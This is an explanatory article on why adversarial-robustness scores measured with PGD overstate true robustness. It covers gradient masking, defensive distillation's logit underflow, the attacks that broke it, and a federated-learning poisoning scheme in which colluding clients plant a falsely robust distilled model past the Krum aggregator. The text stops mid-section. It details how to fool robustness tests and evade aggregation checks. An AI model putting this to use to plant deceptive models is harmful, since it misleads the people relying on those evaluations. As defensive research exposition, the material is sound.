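# Apparent and True Adversarial Robustness: Why Defences That Pass PGD Tests Fail Under Adaptive Attacks

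## What PGD accuracy measures and what it leaves open

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify inputs correctly after someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to them. Researchers usually measure it by running one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and counting the inputs that the model still gets right. That count can greatly overstate robustness. In *FAT*, a paper on training shared among many participants, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) planted a digit classifier whose accuracy was 81.99% under PGD but 0.29% after a small change to the attack.

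### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against such inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the usual way on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% when they were altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack.

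An accuracy figure under attack means little without a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most image experiments the goal is any wrong answer, though a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A budget, ε (epsilon), limits the attacker's capability by capping the distance between the original image and the altered one. The most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then beat guessing.

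PGD accuracy depends heavily on the budget, even well below that limit. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network to withstand changes of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. The network's accuracy under PGD was 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A threat model also should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that if an attack succeeds on two models, taking ten seconds on one and one second on the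 other, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within a pixel budget. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the convention because a model that fails within such a narrow, well-defined range will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### How PGD works

A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

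$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class $y$ received:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.17. An attacker tries to raise the loss until another class has the highest probability.

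The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction for each pixel: whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. PGD follows that direction in small steps. From the current image $x^{t}$ it computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

The sign step moves each pixel up or down by the same amount α, regardless of the gradient's size. The projection Π then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1. The attack normally starts at a random point within these limits, because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. A tester may also restart the attack several times from new random points, and counts the image as broken if any run fools the model.

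Everything here depends on the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient in this expression approaches zero. The sign step still works with a tiny gradient because it ignores the gradient's size, but if computer arithmetic rounds a pixel's gradient to exactly zero, the step leaves that pixel unchanged. A model's confidence also depends partly on the scale of its logits. Multiplying them all by a large constant drives the top probability towards 1 without changing any decision.

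On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to ε = 0.3 and ran 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, but the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge may be unable to reach the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set ε to 8/255 (about 0.03) and used steps of 2/255, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test; Zizzo and colleagues took 10.

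PGD accuracy depends on the attack's settings as well as the model, and more steps or restarts lower it. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps, 91.8% against a single run of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Zizzo and colleagues saw a larger effect on a more varied set of handwritten characters, where 100 steps and 40 restarts cut the measured accuracy of all their models by 10 to 20%, for reasons they had not identified.

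### True robustness, and bounds from either side

The quantity that people actually want makes no mention of any attack. True robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$R_{\text{true}} = \text{share of } (x,y) \text{ with } c(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \text{ such that } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $c(x')$ is the class the model picks. Apparent robustness replaces "all $x'$" with the one $x'$ that a particular attack returned.

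Random sampling cannot establish true robustness, which depends on the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand draws can give a stable estimate of an average, but random draws may never include the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An exact search through the allowed changes is also usually infeasible for all but small networks, so evaluators have to bound true robustness from above and below.

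- An image that an attack breaks is certainly not robust, so true robustness can be no higher than the share of images that survive.
- An image that a correct proof covers is certainly robust, so true robustness can be no lower than the share that proofs cover, the certified accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the model classifies 950 of them correctly. PGD breaks 150 of those, which leaves 800 and an apparent robustness of 80%. A second attack breaks 500 of the 800, and the figure drops to 30%. A proof shows that 100 of the remaining 300 are robust, but the other 200 are unresolved because they survived both attacks and have no proof. True robustness therefore lies between 10% and 30%, so the 80% measured with PGD was at least 50 points too high.

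Testers have to combine the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose the second attack, run alone on all 950 images, had broken the same 500 and none of the 150 that PGD broke. Accuracy under that attack would have been 45%, and a table listing 80% for one attack and 45% for the other would not have shown that the two together lower the upper bound to 30%. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both therefore advise testers to take the most successful attack on each image before averaging.

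Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called this gap obscurity. Measured in accuracy, it is apparent robustness minus true robustness, and it depends on the attack as well as the model. They also point out that it differs from ordinary measurement error. Accuracy on a random test set is as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low, but any error from a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images does not correct this.

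Sometimes the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% that kept 93.96% under their attacks, so its true robustness is known to within 0.64 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) closed the gap for two networks, with either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image. In every MNIST and CIFAR-10 case it compared, its method also proved more errors than PGD had found. Most published robustness figures are upper bounds with no proven lower bound, because proofs take a lot of computation on large networks and often work well only on models built to make them easy.

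### Why an attack can miss

When PGD fails on an image, either no allowed change fools the model or PGD missed one that does. It often misses them because of gradient masking, which means any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool it. Masking is easy to produce. Uesato and colleagues note that one can replace the softmax with a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. The output is then flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though every adversarial example for the original model still works.

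An attacker can get around a masked gradient with a transfer attack, which crafts inputs on a substitute model with usable gradients and then tries them on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. A successful attack shows that the target is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness, because the two models may just make different mistakes.

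Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. The attacker might change the loss function, rescale the logits, or route the gradient around a component that blocks it. The attacker has the advantage, because one working method refutes a defence, while the defender has to argue that no method works, including those nobody has thought of yet. Carlini and colleagues regard tests with off-the-shelf attacks as necessary but "of very limited utility", because the designers of those attacks tuned them on earlier defences.

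### Why PGD became the standard, and what that assumed

PGD earned its reputation partly by exposing a weaker test. In adversarial training, the developer trains a model on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

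in which the inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst change δ and the outer minimum is the choice of weights θ that keeps even that worst loss low. The attack used for the inner search makes a large difference. When they trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, it scored 95.1% under FGSM, which is higher than its 90.3% on untouched images, and 0.0% under PGD. The network had fitted itself to the narrow set of changes that a single step can produce. Training with PGD gave a network that kept 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

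PGD had exposed weaknesses that FGSM missed, and a stronger attack might do the same to PGD. Mądry and colleagues addressed this concern at the ICLR conference in 2018. They took five test images from each data set, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this the researchers conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist, but thought that gradient methods would have a hard time finding them.

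Later tests have mostly confirmed the PGD accuracy of networks trained with PGD. Uesato and colleagues attacked one such network with a method that estimates slopes from finite changes to the input instead of using the model's gradients. The method succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein, lowered that model's accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. An error of three points is tolerable for many purposes, and PGD takes little compute. Durgule still describes accuracy under a fixed PGD attack as the typical measure of robustness in 2026.

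The argument may not hold for other models. The 100,000 restarts came from networks with ordinary training and networks with PGD training, and whether losses cluster the same way on a model with a new defence has to be tested separately. Losses can also cluster when the attack fails. If the gradient is zero throughout the allowed range, every run stalls near its starting point, and the losses may agree closely because none of the runs made progress.

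The conjecture also concerns one loss function at a time. An attacker who rescales the logits before taking the gradient still uses first-order information, but about a different function, which can have a nonzero gradient where the original loss is flat. The attack that reduced the planted model of Zizzo and colleagues to 0.29% was of this kind. A high PGD score therefore does not establish resistance to all gradient-based attacks, although the 2018 argument seems to imply that it does.

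Mądry and colleagues ran into the problem with their own MNIST network. They had trained it against ℓ∞ changes and then tested it with the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of a change instead of the change to each pixel. PGD found no adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, large enough to change which digit a person would see, so the apparent robustness could hardly be real. An attack that uses only the model's final decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was significantly more brittle. In the final version of their paper, from 2019, they acknowledge that PGD overestimates the robustness in this case. They suggest that this may be because the first layer had learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold, which can mask the gradient. If so, the masking was an unintended result of PGD training.

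## Defensive distillation: large logits that stop gradient attacks

Defensive distillation is a training method that gives a classifier very large logits, often so large that an attacker's computer rounds the gradient to zero. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as protection against adversarial examples, and their tests seemed to show almost complete success. The next year, two other researchers broke it, mainly by dividing the logits by a constant. This case of gradient masking is unusually easy to understand because a few lines of arithmetic show how the training procedure makes the original attack fail.

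### The training procedure

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, in which a small network learns from the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size. They also used a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit before the exponential:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature gives flatter probabilities, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The procedure has four steps.

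1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, where the ordinary label is just 7.
3. Train a second network, the student, on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the student at T = 1.

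Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the student from fitting the training images too tightly, so that its output would change more smoothly around each image. They also argued that, if the logits stay fixed, the sensitivity of the output probabilities to each pixel contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive. The deployed network runs at T = 1, which removes that factor, but they believed training had already built the lower sensitivity into the weights. They left the formal analysis of this step to future work.

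They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it picks the pixels whose change would most raise the score of a chosen target class relative to the other classes. They took 100 test images from each data set, tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and stopped an attempt after it had changed 112 features. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose.

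| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points, so the protection looked almost free.

In the same paper, distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Gradients this small could come from a numerical failure as well as from the smoother model that Papernot and colleagues inferred, because they computed everything in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero soon afterwards.

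The second measurement is the network's confidence. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 student classified 81.39% of the test images correctly. Its average confidence, counting wrong answers as zero, was 81.06%, so when it was right, it gave the correct class an average probability of more than 99%.

### Why the logits grow

During training, the logits are divided by T before the loss is computed. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 5, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. At T = 1, the prediction is confident and the loss is low. At T = 100, the same logits become 0.05, 0.01 and 0, so the three probabilities are nearly equal and the loss is high. Training can lower the loss by raising the logits to 500, 100 and 0, which become 5, 1 and 0 after division. When the developer resets the temperature to 1 after training, the network uses these large logits undivided.

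The argument about the factor of 1/T fails for the same reason. It depends on the logits staying fixed, but training scales them up by roughly as much as the temperature scales them down.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the logits grew on MNIST. The sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 at T = 100, an 83-fold increase, somewhat short of 100-fold. The sums varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, saw logits grow about 15-fold at T = 30 in a network that distinguished only two digits.

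The soft labels probably contribute nothing. Papernot and colleagues thought they did, because 86% of attacks still succeeded against a network trained with a cruder kind of softened label, which gives every wrong class the same small value. They attributed the difference to the information in the teacher's probabilities about which classes resemble each other. Katzir and Elovici later trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher, and then reset the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and resistant as a network trained with the full procedure, which suggests that the high temperature is enough on its own.

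### How the gradient vanishes

The effect on an attacker follows from the cross-entropy loss, $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to one logit has two parts. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the probability $p_i$, and the first term contributes −1 if $i$ is the correct class $y$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y].$$

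The chain rule turns these derivatives into the input gradient that Croce and Hein write out, in which the correct class's logit has the weight $-(1-p_y)$ and every other logit has the weight $p_i$. The probabilities sum to 1, so $1-p_y$ equals the total probability of the wrong classes, and the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each wrong class adds to the gradient the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's, weighted by its current probability, so the gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 1.

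The weight $p_i$ is at most $e^{-(z_y - z_i)}$, so it shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two logits grows. With a gap of 5, the weight is at most 0.007. Multiplying every logit by 20 also multiplies the slopes $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$ by 20, but it raises the gap to 100, where the weight is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

PGD would still work in exact arithmetic because its sign step ignores the gradient's size. The class with the second-highest logit would contribute most to the gradient, and PGD would push the image towards that class. The attack fails only when rounding makes the gradient zero or gives it the wrong sign.

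### What 32-bit arithmetic does to the gradient

The smallest positive value a 32-bit floating-point number can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything much smaller becomes zero, which is called underflow. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) puts the threshold at a gap of about 103.28 between the two largest logits. Beyond that gap, every wrong class has a computed probability of exactly zero, so the whole gradient is zero too. PGD then returns its random starting point unchanged, and the test only measures accuracy on slightly noisy images.

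The gradient goes wrong at a much smaller gap. At about 17, the runner-up's contribution is already too small to change a sum that begins with 1, so the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. The factor $1-p_y$ becomes zero, which removes the correct class's term from the gradient, while the other probabilities stay tiny but nonzero. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit by 1 and the correct class's logit by 3. The attacker should darken that pixel, but the computed gradient includes only the runner-up's increase, so PGD brightens it.

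An example with logits 200, 50 and 0, where the first class is correct, shows both why gradient attacks fail and how to fix them. A logit's "weight" is the number that multiplies its gradient.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Weight | Logit ÷ 100 | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

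The second class's true probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, far too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to hold. Dividing the logits by 100 makes all three weights usable again. By the chain rule, this also divides the gradient by 100, but the sign step is unaffected because it uses only the sign of each component. The first class has the largest logit before and after the division, so the model's decision doesn't change.

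An attacker with white-box access can divide the logits in their own copy of the model and use the result only to choose the direction of each step. The attacker then tests the finished image on the original model, and the attack succeeds only if that model misclassifies it.

Raising the numerical precision instead works less well. Yu and Xu put the underflow threshold for 64-bit arithmetic at a logit gap of about 744, so underflow would no longer affect the example above. But a 64-bit number holds only about 16 significant digits, so the computer would still round $p_y$ to 1 and lose the term for the correct class. In their experiments, higher precision only raised the gap at which the attack failed, and it took considerably more computing time.

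### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

The original evidence for defensive distillation predates PGD, which Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. Papernot and colleagues tested the defence only against the saliency map attack. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that even for an attacker who knew of the defence, it was "not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

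Carlini and Wagner first asked why the saliency map attack failed. The attack has two versions, and large logits make both fail. Papernot and colleagues had used the version that differentiates the output probabilities, which stop responding to small changes once one of them has reached 1. The version that differentiates the logits avoids this problem, but it gives equal weight to changes in every logit. It can reject a pixel that would raise the target class by 10 because the same pixel would raise the least likely class by 15, even though the network has no chance of predicting that class. This flaw does little harm on ordinary networks, but distillation makes it worse by enlarging the logits.

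They fixed the attack by dividing the logits by T before differentiating the probabilities. The division prevents saturation, and the softmax gives unlikely classes little weight. They also made two smaller changes, replacing a product in the pixel-selection rule with a difference and searching single pixels instead of pairs. Papernot and colleagues had reported a 0.45% attack success rate against a network distilled at T = 100. At the same temperature, the modified attack reached its chosen target class on 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average, or less than 5% of the image.

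Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and had to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks. Still, it gives no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

In a longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, avoided the softmax altogether. Their attacks look for a small change δ that minimises

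$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target class, $c$ balances the two terms, and κ sets how decisively the target must win. The second term contains only a difference between logits. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with weights of 1 and −1, so a confident model cannot make it underflow.

These attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under three different measures of distance. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be, so the distances are more informative than the success rate. With a randomly chosen target, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16 on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.18 on a distilled one, both well within the usual budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.013 to 0.023, or about 6/255, which is still inside the usual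 budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value", which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older saliency map attack again failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average distance to the adversarial examples that the new attack found was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a higher temperature made the older attack fail without moving adversarial examples further away, because the experiment used the same networks for both attacks.

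Carlini and Wagner's third test was a transfer attack, which built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one, without using the distilled network's parameters. Examples that barely fool one network often fail on another, so Carlini and Wagner raised κ to get examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, but transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

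### The one-step attack

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel defended the method with a new test in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They used the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The attack fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of the images and a network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%. They did not discuss the modified saliency map attack.

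Underflow alone can produce this result. A later paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), examined the supposed adversarial examples for distilled models and found that the attack had not changed the images at all, because the gradients had vanished. The distilled models no longer appeared robust when tested on images altered using a different model.

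Carlini and Wagner report a result that fits this explanation less well. They say that dividing the logits by T does not make the one-step attack succeed, although it does for other attacks, and that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon." The evidence for this is thin, because in the report they cite, Papernot and McDaniel give success rates at different training temperatures but never mention dividing the logits during the attack.

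Katzir and Elovici give some reason to doubt that the one-step result reflects real robustness. They trained a network to tell two digits apart, distilled it at T = 30, and attacked it with untargeted and targeted gradient-sign methods. The untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the correct class, mostly failed, including an iterative version that is essentially PGD without the random start. The targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, succeeded even with a single step.

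The formula for the derivative explains the difference. If the attacker uses the target class $t$ as the label and the model is confident in the correct class, the weight on the target logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1, and the weight on the correct logit is $p_y$, which is close to 1. Neither underflows. With only two classes, raising the loss for the correct class and lowering it for the target class both follow the sign of $\nabla_x(z_t - z_y)$. In exact arithmetic, the two attacks would therefore take identical steps and succeed or fail together, so the gap between them must come from rounding.

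This makes the claim about division more puzzling, since dividing the logits should restore the same direction in the two-class case. With ten classes the directions can differ, and a single step is a weak attack. Even on an ordinary MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack reached a random target class only 42% of the time. It takes one large step using the gradient at the original image, while PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step. A distilled network may curve enough that one large step fails where many small ones succeed, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

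Katzir and Elovici's derivation shows that raising a model's confidence cannot hide the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy loss, provided that the software combines the softmax and the logarithm into one formula. Software that computes the probability first gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is useless to the attacker. This may be why Carlini and Wagner saw vanishing gradients even in targeted attacks. But an attacker can have a good gradient and still find no fooling input within the budget, as seems to happen on many images with the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The derivation therefore does not support Katzir and Elovici's broader conclusion that, because training relies on the same gradient, blocking targeted attacks would require a network that cannot learn.

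By May 2017 the defence's creators had given up on its original form. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that it "can now be evaded" and named transferred examples and gradient masking as the causes. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs. To check for masking, they compared attacks on the model itself with attacks transferred from other models and found similar error rates. They tested only on MNIST, called the evaluation preliminary, and reported that one optimisation-based attack could still succeed at some settings.

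### The same failure without distillation

A network can develop huge logits even when it is trained without a temperature. In Neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence, Yu and Xu found gaps between the top two logits in the thousands, far beyond the underflow threshold. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, a later paper by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that this model's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.12% under 100 steps of PGD with the ordinary loss. When they rescaled the logits, accuracy fell to 40.12%.

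The attacker can use their method without knowing a training temperature. Yu and Xu had divided the logits by the current gap between the top two, which sets the gap to 1 whatever the model's scale. The 2025 version recalculates the best factor at every step. Some later attacks get a similar effect from loss functions that do not depend on the scale of the logits. Yu and Xu found that rounding errors grow again as the scaled gap approaches zero, so the divisor should not be too large.

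Neural level sets was an extreme case, since rescaling lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at 8/255. Yu and Xu also stress that gradient attacks fail for reasons other than rounding. Two of the three models whose logits they plotted had gaps of 10 or less, too small for underflow. Dividing the logits is a quick test for underflow, but a model that passes may still mask its gradients in another way. A large drop, like the 39 points for neural level sets, proves that the original PGD score was wrong. In the federated experiment of Zizzo and colleagues, malicious participants used distillation to cause underflow on purpose.

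## Krum distillation: a falsely robust model planted in federated training

Defensive distillation misled its inventors about its robustness, and in 2020 Zizzo and colleagues showed that attackers can use it to mislead others deliberately. The attackers join a federated training run and replace the adversarially trained model with a distilled one. When the organiser, who asked for adversarial training, tests the model with PGD, it scores about as well as an adversarially trained model should.

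### Training on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning trains one model on data that many owners keep to themselves. Several hospitals, for example, might want a joint classifier without sharing patient records. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a repeated cycle in which a central server first sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, which is either the new weights or the change in them. The server then combines the updates into the next model, usually by averaging them.

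The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't check how a client computed its update. If the server averages the updates, a single dishonest client can force the average to take any value, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. With 51 clients, a client that knows the other 50 updates can do this by multiplying the average it wants by 51, subtracting the other updates and sending the result. Computer scientists use the word Byzantine for participants that may do anything, through malice or malfunction.

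In federated adversarial training, each client also runs PGD against the current model on its own images and trains on the results. Zizzo and colleagues made half of every batch adversarial. They split the data equally among 51 honest clients, all of which took part in every round. On MNIST, the federated model had 90.92% accuracy under PGD, compared with 92.76% for a centrally trained model. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 35.59% and 38.58%. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, at 69.41% and 80.35%.

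### How Krum picks one update

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum as a replacement for averaging, and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours and throws the others away. If there are $n$ clients and at most $f$ of them are malicious, each update $V_i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2,$$

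where $N(i)$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score wins.

Leaving out the distant updates blocks one attack. If the score counted the distances to all updates, all but one of the attackers could send updates far off in some direction, shifting the average of the whole set that way, and the last attacker could send exactly that average. Krum would then select the last attacker's update, because the average has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the set.

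Krum requires $2f+2 < n$, so with 51 clients it allows for at most 24 malicious ones. Zizzo and colleagues used all 24. Krum then scores each update by its distances to the nearest 51 − 24 − 2 = 25 other updates.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction for training, but only if the honest updates agree closely. The true gradient must be longer than the typical error of an honest update by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For 51 clients, this factor is about 20 when $f$ is 10 and about 177 when $f$ is 24. Averaging over a batch of images shrinks the error by the square root of the batch size. If the error from a single image were as long as the true gradient, each client would need a batch of more than 31,000 images when $f$ is 24. Zizzo and colleagues used batches of 64, and each of their clients held fewer than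 1,200 MNIST training images. The proof almost certainly doesn't cover their experiment. It also concerns only progress in training, so it wouldn't rule out a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

### Why colluding clients can win

Krum's weak point is that malicious clients can serve as each other's neighbours. The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Zizzo and colleagues, who don't report whether their attackers coordinated their updates.

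Suppose all 24 attackers send the same update. Each attacker then has 23 neighbours at distance zero, so only 2 of its 25 nearest neighbours are honest. An honest client's 25 nearest neighbours are other honest clients, whose updates differ from its own because they trained on different images.

Distances here are in units of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. In a network with many weights, the honest clients' random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 1 + 1 = 2. An honest client's score is about 25 × 2 = 50. If the attackers' update lies at a distance $D$ from the honest average, its squared distance to an honest update is about $D^2+1$, and its score is $2(D^2+1)$. This is below 50 when $D$ is less than about 4.9, so Krum can select the attackers' update even when it is almost five times as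 far from the average as a typical honest update.

With fewer attackers, they have much less room. The next figures assume that the server still allows for 24.

| Attackers sending the same update | Honest clients among each attacker's 25 neighbours | Largest distance at which they win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 2 | 4.9 |

Fang and colleagues exploited this weakness by sending one malicious update for Krum to pick and using the others to make that choice more likely. They controlled 20 of 100 clients and knew only what those 20 knew, but raised the error rate of a Krum-trained MNIST network from 11% to 75%. With cruder attacks, such as training on wrong labels, the error rate was 10%. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, Krum selects identical malicious updates that point in the opposite direction to the honest average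 when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by exactly three, as 27 and 24 do here.

A lone attacker can get Krum to pick its update, but has to keep that update close to the others. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) controlled one client in ten and penalised its update for differing from the previous round's average honest update. Krum picked the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server averaged the updates, they had to multiply the malicious part by ten to keep the other clients from diluting it. Against Krum, a factor of two was enough, because Krum uses the update it picks without averaging it with the others.

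### Swapping in a distilled model

Most of these earlier attackers wanted to make the model visibly worse. Zizzo and colleagues' attackers instead keep its PGD score high while removing its true robustness. In each round, a malicious client performs defensive distillation on its own data at a temperature of 100, starting both the teacher and the student from the server's current weights. It then sends the student's weights to the server as if they came from adversarial training.

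The server knows nothing about the temperature and runs the model at the usual setting of 1, where its large logits stall PGD.

At first, Krum rejected the distilled models. Retraining all the weights moved the models too far from the honest updates, since an honest client trained on only one batch before sending its update. The attackers got past Krum by retraining only the layer with the fewest weights.

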